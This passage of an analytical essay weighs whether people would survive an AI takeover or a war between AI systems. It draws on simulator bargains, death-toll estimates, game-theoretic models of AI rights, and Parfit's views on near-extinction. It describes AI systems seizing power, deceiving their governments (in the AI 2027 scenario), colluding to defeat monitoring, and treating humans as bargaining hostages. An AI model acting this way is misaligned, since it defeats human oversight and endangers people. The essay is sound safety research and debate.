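The experiment provides little evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. The model gave up nothing by choosing one answer over another, and different wording might have changed its choices. It also had only two options at a time, whereas a superintelligence could create options that no researcher had thought to ask about. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a system acting nicely 95% of the time is not therefore "95 percent nice", because it could have many reasons for behaving well in its present circumstances. In Payne's war games, later models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, so any value they placed on human lives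 did not restrain them much in that role.

### A bargain with simulators

A victor that does not care about people might still spare them if another party would give it something in exchange. The most unusual version is acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

People could not easily make such a trade with the AI system they are building. Soares compares this to a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the other player does, so the other player does better by betraying it. Developers who cannot tell whether a system would repay them are in the same position, because they release trustworthy and treacherous systems alike.

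Matolcsi therefore looks for a trading partner who can check what the AI does. He imagines a civilisation like ours that builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and then spreads across much of the universe. The civilisation uses some of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build superintelligence. The simulations are so good that a young AI inside one cannot tell it from the real world.

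In some of these simulations, an AI takes over. The simulators want it to prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite itself so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it does not, it can expect at most a server to run on.

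Now consider an AI that has just taken over the real world. It knows that such simulations may exist and that it could be in one. Sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real, and gains it ten if its world is a simulation. If it puts the probability of a simulation at s and cares only about the number of planets it gets, it should spare people when

10 × s > 1 × (1 − s)

which means s has to be greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

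The AI has to rewrite itself to make its promise permanent before it is intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. It may later become almost certain that its world is real, but it will still be bound by the promise. Under Matolcsi's rules, any attempt to test for a simulation before the rewrite counts as a failure.

He would reward partial compliance too. The reward shrinks as the AI kills more people while taking over, but he would still give it two planets for leaving some people permanently alive and free. He would also give it two if it killed everyone and ran copies of their minds, as long as the copies had experiences like those of living people. These terms would give a victor a reason to leave at least some survivors, even if it had already killed billions.

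An AI with limited ambitions might accept a deal that is better for people. If it only wanted to survive, for example, the simulators could guarantee its survival in return for the AI handing power to a successor that shared human values. Matolcsi proposes giving it a 50% chance of survival if it only left people alone, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily.

### Whether the bargain would hold

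One problem is that an AI might recognise the real world. Soares suggests that it could check how much computing power was available, or make very clever trades and see whether the stock market reacted as a real one would. Matolcsi replies that simulators with the resources of many galaxies could interfere with the AI's senses and even its reasoning. An AI could not rule this out while it was still young.

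Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to people in particular, when they might equally well reward an AI for building giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a civilisation like ours would have an unusually strong reason to simulate this period, so an AI should take them more seriously than other possible simulators. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about beings nobody has observed.

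The bargain also depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. If a fraction P of them do, and each successful one runs N simulations and pays ten planets in each, sparing people is worthwhile for the AI when

10 × N × P > 1 × (1 − P)

A successful civilisation therefore has to hand over more than (1 − P)/P planets in total. If 1% of civilisations succeed, the break-even point is 99 planets, which is almost nothing to a civilisation with billions of galaxies. But Soares suspects that our own success or failure is already largely settled. If success depended on winning 75 coin tosses in a row, P would be about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the civilisation would have to hand over more planets than there are stars within its reach.

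Matolcsi answers that the relevant number is the success rate of civilisations roughly like ours, not our own chances from today's position. A civilisation that resembled ours 200 years ago could have taken a better path since. This reply works only if the AI accepts such a broad comparison.

The AI may also lose much more than one planet by sparing people, because protecting them delays its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources, allowing for aliens that might claim some of them first. He suggests offering the AI one part in ten million instead of ten planets. Since the reward is still ten times the loss, the AI would again need to think it at least 9% likely that it was in a simulation. But a successful civilisation would no longer have enough resources for the bargain if P were below about one in a hundred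 million.

Soares guesses that a surviving human civilization would rather use its resources to improve its own universe than accept the bargain. Matolcsi concedes that this is right for someone who simply wants as much total happiness as possible, because the bargain gives up several planets in one world to save one in another. But he would accept it out of a more ordinary wish that his friends and their children not die, and only a small number of rich people in the future would have to agree with him.

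Matolcsi published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and conclude that people might run such simulations. *Message to Any Future AI*, which has the same purpose, collects around 40 arguments for preserving humanity, most of them similar to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of a huge reward justifies a modest sacrifice. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) argues more generally that strong agents should protect weak ones in case somebody is testing them. One commenter objects that a few people's unusual plans are poor evidence of how common such tests are in the universe, especially if those people only want to fool a superintelligence.

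### Aliens and other powerful beings

If the victor eventually met an alien civilisation that cared about people, it could sell that civilisation the people it had spared, or recordings of their brains. This trade would not require simulations or unusual theories of decision-making. Soares thinks anyone who hopes for outside help should concentrate on this possibility, because it has fewer steps that could go wrong.

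The reader who proposed the point system gives trade with aliens a 5 to 10% chance of making an AI care about people's survival, compared with about 1% for concern from training and 1% for acausal trade with other human civilisations. The aliens would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, not just be kind in general, and regret it so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for it.

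The victor might also have to wait a very long time to complete a sale to aliens. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have reached Earth already. Even if both sides expanded towards each other at almost the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet. Recordings would be much easier to keep for that long than a living population, so a victor interested only in this sale might not keep anyone alive.

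The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a broader form of outside influence in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). His "cosmic host" is whatever beings have the most power at the largest scale, such as simulators, distant superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. The host could influence places it does not control by rewarding or punishing behaviour there in ways the inhabitants care about. If its members agree on common norms, a newcomer has a practical reason to respect them.

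Bostrom is writing about the kind of superintelligence people should build, but a victor could apply the same reasoning to itself. It might spare people in case more powerful beings disapproved of killing them. But nobody knows what norms such beings would hold. Bostrom warns that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable. He also says that more powerful civilisations may have more say over the norms, which would not favour the losers of an AI war.

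*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions, including that aliens and superintelligences would come to think alike. A cautious victor might still preserve people while it looked for evidence, because it could not easily undo their extinction. But that would only be a reason to delay killing them, and it might not last.

### What the estimates say

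In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and the expected death toll would be about half of all people. His estimate does not cover a victory by an AI system that still obeys a government.

He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%. This gives

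0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves people from industrial expansion. He then makes the estimate a little more optimistic, partly because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources.

A small motive to spare people could fail for several reasons. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss. It might be in an industrial race with other AIs. Or it might never get round to protecting people, much as large organisations are usually bad at tiny tasks unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt considers this last possibility unlikely.

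| Cause of death | Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths | His estimate of the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| A desire to kill people or remake them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed overall is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. Christiano similarly estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions.

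In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans began to heat up, and that the AI would then exterminate them to remove the threat. He also expects deaths to rise sharply once armies, hospitals and power grids stop working.

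Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These estimates include scenarios without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. Greenblatt's comparable figure is 50%.

Even these two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. Levin does not show his calculation, but one gets 89% by treating only the first two outcomes as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second:

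(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

A takeover that killed almost nobody would then be missing from his figure, although Greenblatt's definition includes it. If such takeovers made up 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points, his estimate would fall to 33/47, or about 70%. His argument about resistance is also less convincing for a very powerful victor, which could guard or disarm people instead of exterminating them.

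### How a war would change them

A war might favour systems that spend nothing on anyone else, but how strongly depends on how much a kind system gives up while it is fighting. If two equal systems double their industry every month and one of them uses 1% of its growth to protect people for a year, its share of their combined industry falls from 50% to about 48%. If its chance of winning falls by the same amount, a single war does little to eliminate such systems. The effect could be much larger over many wars or among thousands of competitors.

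A system with only a slight concern for people might not be at any disadvantage, because it would not act on that concern until it had won. Competition mainly works against systems that care enough to make large sacrifices during the war. A war could therefore lower the 30% chance Greenblatt gives to a large motive without much changing the 85% chance he gives to a small one.

But a system that cares about people could stop caring during the war. A rival can threaten people to extract concessions from it, which gives it a reason to edit the concern out of itself. Training could have the same result. Christiano accepts that AI systems would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training them in situations where kindness was a serious handicap, and a long war would provide many such situations.

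The victor also might not accept acausal bargains. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a way of making decisions can be best by its own standards without helping an agent acquire more resources. War favors systems that are good at winning in this world, whatever they believe about simulators.

A bargain with simulators would not protect people very well during the fighting either. Matolcsi admits that an AI in a hurry to beat its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction. It would lose part of the simulators' reward if it killed people, but it could gain the whole universe by winning if its world was real. In his example, the AI would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea but might well attack the United States.

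The race itself could also make a small motive fail more often than Greenblatt's 20%. The table below shows the results if it fails half the time, an arbitrary figure. The sceptical reader puts the chance that the victor has a small motive at no more than 10 to 15%, and the table uses 12%.

| Chance that a small motive exists | Chance that it is enough | Chance that it exists and is enough |
|---|---|---|
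| 85% (Greenblatt) | 80% | 68% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 50% | 43% |
| 12% (sceptical reader) | 80% | 10% |
| 12% (sceptical reader) | 50% | 6% |

Disagreement about whether the motive exists makes more difference than the assumed effect of the race. But the table covers only deaths from industrial expansion. A war between equals would probably kill more than the quarter of people Greenblatt expects to die in the takeover itself, and the victor's motives could help only those still alive at the end.

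## Whether people would have a place in a peace between AI systems

A war between equally powerful AI systems may end in a settlement, and a good enough settlement may prevent the war. People's survival would then depend on whether the terms protect them. Nobody has seen a settlement of this kind, so the arguments about it rest on legal theory, simple games, one detailed piece of fiction and past treaties between human powers.

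### Sheltering under the machines' law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about whether AI systems have the right values and more about whether they obey the law. He compares this to choosing a country to move to. Most people would look for a place where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and they were safe from robbery and murder, rather than compare the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. Once machines are vastly more capable than people, the decision is more like choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have no skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property.

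Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a very long time, as long as the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people. Rivalry makes such law more likely, because a singleton would have no rivals and need no law. Several systems of similar strength would need rules about who owns which data centre, and people might benefit from those rules too.

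But why would the systems let people keep what they own? One possible reason is that seizing the property of the weakest owners would alarm the next weakest. Suppose people own a share h of everything and the systems own the rest. If the systems seize the people's share, the smaller systems start to arm themselves and trade less, and the systems together lose a fraction d of what they already had. Seizure pays only when

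h > d × (1 − h)

If the alarm costs the systems 1% of their property, they gain by robbing people only if people own more than about 1% of everything. People would therefore be safer owning very little than owning a lot, and a share far smaller than 1% would still support everyone on Earth.

The argument fails if the smaller systems see no resemblance between themselves and people. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post about whether a variety of AI systems would keep each other in check, raises this problem by pointing out that people are generally better off dealing with each other voluntarily, but still neuter cats. Simple rules that cover everyone may suit people because they find it hard to agree on good complicated ones. AI systems might not have this difficulty, and could agree, for example, to protect only owners that can inspect another system's code. A rule that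 left out only people would alarm no AI system, so d would be close to zero.

The law would also have to protect the right things. One question in the same post is whether the waste heat from a large population of AI systems would count as something done to people against their will. If it did not, the heat could destroy every harvest on Earth while people still legally owned the farms.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

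In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein work out in more detail how property and contracts could prevent a war. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. They model a conflict between people and AI systems of very roughly human ability, treating each side as a single player.

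Today, the company that makes an AI system owns it. The company gains by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals differ from the company's, and the system can pursue its own goals only if it prevents this. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

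| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whether or not people attack. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they do, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. People are in the same position, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they would each have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

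A law against deleting or retraining AI systems would improve matters only slightly. People would still make the AI work for them, which Salib and Goldstein represent with payoffs of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people. The AI would accept this because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. The peace would depend on people continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

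This peace is also fragile. The AI has to get more than 1,000 from obeying, and people have to get more than 3,000 from exploiting it, so they must have more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of this law could keep the peace. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, because people would lose whatever it gained from the law.

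Contracts are different because they can make both sides richer. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who could pay her 3 for them. Without a court, either can cheat by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing in return.

| | Both keep the bargain | One cheats the other | Neither delivers nor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforceable contract | 3 each | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the victim | 1 each |
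| Enforceable contract | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |

A court that makes the cheat pay damages reduces the reward for cheating from 5 to 2, so both parties do better by keeping the bargain. People and AI systems could not prevent a war just by signing a contract not to fight, because a serious breach might leave no court to enforce it, and perhaps no people to bring a case. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on billions of ordinary bargains. For example, an AI system might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A war would end all future bargains like this, so both sides would have a reason to avoid war.

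Under the payoffs above, an AI that attacks peaceful people gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, so peace is better for it only if future trade is worth more than 2,000. If trade brings it 100 a year, and later years count as much as the present one, the trade must last more than 20 years. If people will have nothing left to sell after ten years, the trade is worth only 1,000, and the AI does better by attacking now.

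Even expecting trade to end could be dangerous, because each side can foresee that the other will attack once trade stops, and so has a reason to attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein make this point about the law against deletion, which an AI would not trust if it expected people to abolish it eventually. They think comparative advantage would make trade last much longer than many expect. But for trade to last, people's work must also be worth more to the AI system than the land and energy that keep them alive.

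Extensive trade does not guarantee peace either. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so two sides that expect attacks from each other could go to war even though both would prefer to trade. Law can help by giving them a shared expectation of peace. Salib and Goldstein count this as a benefit of law even when nobody can force either side to obey.

Their proposal is one of very few attempts to analyse the problem formally. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on it, describes game-theoretic work on people and advanced AI as almost nonexistent. But the model excludes AI systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because they may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. The winners of an AI war could well be such systems.

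A common objection to the proposal is that AI systems with property rights would soon own nearly everything. Salib has replied that people could still be rich, much as South Korea became rich by trading with the far larger American economy. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with Qatar, since South Korea has its own army to protect what it earns.

People would also struggle to get a fair hearing in court. A human court can be neutral between a buyer and a seller because it depends on neither. After a peace between AI systems, the systems would run the courts. If one of them cheated a woman, she would need the others to side with her against their equal, over a sum that meant nothing to them.

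### Why the systems might bargain without people

Yudkowsky has argued that people could not take part in deals between superintelligences, because they could not reason reliably about the systems' code. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Clifton's value handshake makes this plausible, because each system has to check that the jointly built successor has the agreed goal, and a person could not do that. People would also be hard to trust, since nobody can inspect a human brain to find out whether the person means to keep a promise.

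People would have little to bargain with even if they could follow the talks. In Fearon's model, a party with no chance of winning can demand at most what the other side would lose by fighting it. A strong system might lose very little by fighting people.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could stay safe by setting AI systems to watch each other. Suppose one system designs microscopic machines and another, with different goals, checks the design for hidden dangers. The designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment and people can't, the two can collude without ever exchanging a message. Suppose the checker thinks the plot would succeed with probability s, and people would reward it for an honest report with a fraction r of the universe. It does better by colluding when

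s × 1/2 > r

If people offer a thousandth of the universe, the checker should collude even if the plot has only a 0.3% chance of success. People could promise more, but the checker would have to believe they would keep their promise. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares people in this position to children who govern a city of feuding sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest.

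*Cooperation with and between AGI's* takes a position between Yudkowsky's and the optimists'. It argues that AI systems will probably cooperate more with each other than with people, but that systems of roughly human ability probably could not cooperate as closely as Yudkowsky expects. Evolution strongly favoured people who could understand each other, and developers are not selecting AI systems for this in the same way. People might therefore have some influence for a while, perhaps enough to get some of their values into a goal the systems agree to share.

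The post concludes that people's position would be precarious even then. It compares them to the Amish, who live by their own rules within a much more powerful society. The Amish are thriving in North America, but they could not keep their culture going in Europe.

Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives another reason why a deal with people would be harder to keep than a deal between machines. Some concessions, like the islands that Finland refused to give the Soviet Union, would change the balance of power. An AI system would be weaker in every later dispute if it let people install an off-switch, and people would be weaker if they let the system improve itself.

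Fighting is also harder to limit when the two sides are very different. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let q be the chance that the other side will hold back. Holding back is worthwhile when

0.4 × q > 0.3 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q)

which means that q has to be more than a half. Enemies often become this confident by relying on an obvious boundary, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Game theorists call such a boundary a focal point. It usually has to mean something similar to both sides. One country spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

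AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could agree to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. Their data centres may even be inside human cities. Two AI systems, however, would have a great deal in common. They could agree to leave each other's data centres alone or ban attacks on backups, but neither rule would protect a hospital. The obstacles to limiting a war between people and machines might therefore matter much less between machines.

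Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike. People could give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, or make them citizens of democratic states. People could also publish a list pairing each human city with a group of computers, and threaten to destroy those computers if AI systems destroyed the city. The threat would only work while people could still carry it out. The paper covers AI systems about as powerful as people, and Goldstein says his kind of analysis doesn't apply to far stronger ones, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills.

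### What happened to the allies of Britain and the United States

Kokotajlo compares people to the nations that European powers divided among themselves despite their rivalry. He imagines a Native American prophet who reasons as Hanson does and expects his people to benefit from the laws that European nations use with each other by registering as a nation, signing treaties and relying on the balance of power. The prophet would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects AI systems, even if they are furious rivals, to find a way to leave people out of their deals too.

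Two treaties between Britain and the United States allow a rough test of this comparison. Many Native nations, including most of the Six Nations of the Iroquois, fought on the British side in the American War of Independence. In the Treaty of Paris of 1783, Britain accepted American claims to the land as far west as the Mississippi. Native nations lived on much of this land, but they had no representatives at the talks and the treaty does not mention them.

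Britain did compensate some of its allies with land it still controlled. In 1784, the governor of Quebec granted the Mohawks and others about 950,000 acres along the Grand River, in what is now Ontario. Their descendants have less than 5% of it today.

The winner's allies also did badly. The Oneidas had fought for the Americans, and in 1784 the United States promised that they could keep the lands where they lived. Four years later, New York State obtained nearly all of their roughly six million acres, leaving them about 300,000, and by 1920 they had 32 acres.

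The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, is a better test, because this time Britain tried to protect its Native allies. British negotiators first demanded a permanent Native territory between the United States and Canada, but gave this up when the Americans refused. They settled for Article IX, in which the United States promised to make peace with the Native nations it was still fighting and to restore the possessions and rights those nations had in 1811.

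A few months before the treaty, General Andrew Jackson had forced the Creeks to give up more than 20 million acres. Article IX seemed to give this land back, but the Americans said that their war with the Creeks was already over and kept it. Josiah Francis, a Creek leader, went to London to ask for help. The British government received him politely but would not risk another war over the article. Jackson had Francis hanged in 1818.

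These cases support Kokotajlo's view that powerful rivals can make peace at the expense of weaker allies. But they also show that the allies can be included in the treaty if one of the rivals wants them to be. Article IX failed the Creeks because Britain did not care enough to enforce it. AI systems might be able to make such a clause much stronger by building a successor that could not ignore it.

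Another difference from an AI war is that American settlers wanted the Creeks' land, which was excellent for growing cotton, while Earth would be a tiny part of what a spacefaring AI system could gain. On the other hand, Native nations had warriors, trade goods and knowledge that both empires needed for many years, and people might have nothing comparable to offer.

### The deal in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, describes a settlement between superintelligences in the worse of its two endings. The United States and China each have a superintelligence that secretly pursues its own goals. The two systems advise their governments to end a dangerous arms race by replacing both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which would supposedly serve both nations. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two systems'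 goals, and neither system cares much about people.

The settlement prevents a war, and Consensus-1 keeps the peace while its robots build an enormous industry. But the robots cover more and more of the land with factories and solar panels, and people get in the way. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It also scans some of the victims' brains and stores the data, which would put this at "digital copies only" on the scale of outcomes.

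In the other ending, the American developers slow down and build a system that is really on their side. The Chinese system still has its own goals, and the two systems again make a deal, which gives the Chinese system a claim to resources in distant space. People survive and become very rich, although a small group has far too much power. In Rogue Replication, a later variation on the scenario, AI systems also jointly design a successor, Consensus-1. This version ends well because the systems that build Consensus-1 take both governments' wishes into account.

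In the worse ending, both governments mistake a treaty between their AI systems for one between their peoples. Even a technically perfect way of enforcing a treaty protects people only if the treaty includes them. These stories are not evidence about what would happen, since their writers chose the endings.

### What one caring party could do

Suppose that system A cares about people slightly, system B does not care about them at all, and the two are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If keeping Earth livable takes a billionth of these resources, A can offer B slightly more than a billionth in return for a clause that protects Earth. B should accept, because it ends up with more than it would have had otherwise. The part of its own resources that A has to give up is roughly

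0.000000001 / A's share of the total

| A's share of everything | Part of its own resources that A gives up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billionths |
| 1% | 1 ten-millionth |
| 1 millionth | 1 thousandth |

Even a system with a millionth of all resources could save humanity if it was willing to devote a thousandth of what it had. In the earlier example of two systems in a race, the one that stopped growing for a month to protect people lost a sixth of everything. But a peace settlement can require both systems to hold back, so that neither falls behind by protecting people, and a very small motive to protect them may then be enough.

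This also changes what Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences might do. If each had an independent 10% chance of caring about people, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A system that cared about people could bargain for them even if they did not understand the negotiations. But this again assumes that the systems do not all share the same flaws from training. The caring system would also need something to offer in the talks, and it might already have lost everything in the war.

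An AI system might not care about everyone. A system that served one government could negotiate protection for that country's citizens, or only for its leaders. A bargain that kept the whole planet livable would help other people too, but if it only provided shelters for the people the system cared about, the rest could still die.

B might also demand much more than a billionth. If A would give up a thousandth of everything to save people, B can pretend that it badly wants Earth and ask for nearly that much. They would probably still reach an agreement, but B could learn from it that people make good hostages. A could reduce the danger by announcing in advance that it would never give B more than B would actually lose by sparing people.

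Whether a friendly system would have a share of influence to bargain with depends partly on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people with AI on their side can copy any strategy an unfriendly AI system could use to gain lasting influence. If that is right, a group of people and friendly systems that starts with 1% of the world's resources should end up with about 1% of the influence over the future. By the calculation above, that would be more than enough to secure people's safety.

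Christiano also explains how the assumption could fail. It may be harder to build an AI system that shares people's goals than one that doesn't, so people might get a weaker system for the same resources. People need food and air, so they are easier to kill or threaten than software with backups. Unfriendly systems may also be better at cooperating with each other, or at persuading people to give up what they have. Most of these weaknesses would matter more in a war, when people would have less time to correct a bad start.

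Even a good settlement might not last. Like Critch, the AI researcher Beren Millidge worries that competition among many AI systems would gradually wear away their concern for people.

Over a long peace, even a modest sacrifice could add up. Suppose two systems start out equal, and one of them gives up a fraction f of its growth rate to help people. By the time the other has grown by a factor of G, the caring system's share of their combined resources is

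1 / (1 + Gᶠ)

The Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use today. If the selfish system grew from today's energy use to that level, a system that gave up 10% of its growth rate would fall from half of their combined resources to about 4%. One that gave up 1% would still have about 42%, and one that gave up a billionth would lose almost nothing.

Millidge also warns that, however much the systems spend, their values could drift as they learned from each other and reconsidered their opinions. Nearly any random change would take those values further from what people want. If a system had a 0.1% chance each year of losing its concern for people, it would have only about a 37% chance of still caring about them after a thousand years.

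He does see some advantages in a world with many AI systems. Developers could learn from mistakes in the early ones, and the weaker systems could form coalitions against any system that became too strong. He also expects that systems would be very hard to dislodge once they had settled distant regions of space. They might then keep what they had without growing as fast as their rivals, so the pressure to abandon people could be greatest before the systems spread into space.

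A successor like Consensus-1 could prevent drift if its builders made the protection of people a permanent part of its goal. But people could not renegotiate that settlement later. If the first version gave them food, safety and one planet but no say in anything else, their descendants would have to live on those terms.

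## Whether survival without power would be acceptable

A settlement or a slightly kind victor might leave people alive but powerless. Whether that would be acceptable depends on how they would live and on what a person values besides staying alive. Most of the arguments come from moral philosophers writing about nuclear war and other disasters unrelated to AI.

### How the remnant might live

Digital copies of people would depend most heavily on their keepers, because whoever owned the hardware could pause them, edit their memories or run a thousand versions of the same person. They could still live comfortably, since simulating a palace need not take much more energy than simulating a prison cell. If nobody ran the copies, they would only be recordings, which for the people recorded would be much the same as extinction.

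People kept alive by AI systems would have bodies, families and probably excellent doctors. They could be healthier than anyone alive today, but their keepers would decide how many children they had and what they could learn. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman suggests that the AI police guarding people could also staff a human "retirement home" and control its technical infrastructure. That would save resources, but people would then rely on their guards for water and electricity.

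A self-governing group would have its own laws, schools and courts, but it could not decide some matters, such as whether to build powerful computers. Otherwise, daily life might resemble that of a small, peaceful country, except that no ally would help if the victor broke its word. Soares mentions an outcome in which humanity can never leave the solar system or develop advanced technology, though he thinks it unlikely. Shulman replies that a victor could avoid imposing either restriction without giving up much. The survivors could therefore be rich and travel widely but still have no power.

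Comfort would not make these people secure. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave must keep his favour. A remnant would be in the same position. If its keepers have a chance c of changing their minds each year, the remnant's chance of lasting t years is (1 − c)ᵗ. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need c to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion. No human institution has been that reliable, although a machine that had permanently rewritten its own goals might be.

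The remnant would also have no say in what happened elsewhere and might never learn about it. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) considers a civilisation that spreads from its home galaxy at about 26% of the speed of light. Because the universe keeps expanding, signals from half of the space it finally occupies could never reach home, though signals from home could still reach those regions. Even if the remnant's descendants won their freedom, they could never find out what the victor had done there.

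### Parfit's comparison

In the best-known argument about near-extinction, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asks readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believes the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is very much greater.

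Parfit's reason is how long the future could be. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. Parfit adds that people who care little about the total amount of happiness could still agree with him, because extinction would also end science, art and progress towards a just world. Matthew Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, cites an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%.

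The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's comparison in 2019 on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. As Parfit expected, most did not see extinction as uniquely bad, though more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. Warren (2019), in *We’re not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, attributes people's neglect of these consequences to their reliance on gut feelings.

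But Parfit's ranking holds only if the survivors can rebuild. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* makes this assumption explicit when it presents the comparison. Let N be the value of the lives of everyone now alive, F the value of the whole human future, and r the share of that future that the survivors go on to have. Peace is then worth N + F, the war that kills 99% leaves 0.01N + rF, and extinction leaves nothing. Going from 99% to 100% is the greater loss when

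0.01N + rF > 0.99N + (1 − r)F

If F is vastly larger than N, as Parfit believed, r has to be more than about half. If r is less, most of the loss has already happened by the time 99% of people are dead.

The survivors of a nuclear war between states would have the planet to themselves, but after a war between AI systems, r would depend on the victor. Parfit was thinking of a billion years on Earth, so if the survivors governed themselves, kept the planet and grew back to eight billion people, they could have nearly everything he counted. Then r would be close to 1, and his ranking would stand. If the victor instead held the population at the 80 million who survived, about 1% as many people would live in the future, and r would be about 0.01. That outcome would be much closer to extinction than to peace, even if all 80 million had good lives.

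The loss of power is harder to measure for people who care most about science, art and justice. Survivors could still write novels, but the victor would probably have made most scientific discoveries already. Survivors could also make their own society fairer, as long as this didn't require the victor to give anything up.

If r is small, the survival of these 80 million people would save little of the future Parfit had in mind. Killing them would still be unacceptable, and on any ordinary view it would be one of the worst crimes in history.

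### Survival as an existential catastrophe

Writers on the long-term future call the kind of disaster Parfit feared an existential catastrophe, whether or not it kills everyone. Nick Bostrom's definition covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form that it can never escape.

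Both definitions depend mostly on whether the loss is permanent. Suppose AI systems seize power without killing anyone, and eight billion people live in comfort under their rule forever. This is an existential catastrophe if people's potential was to spread through the galaxies and govern themselves. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people would not be one if the survivors recovered completely.

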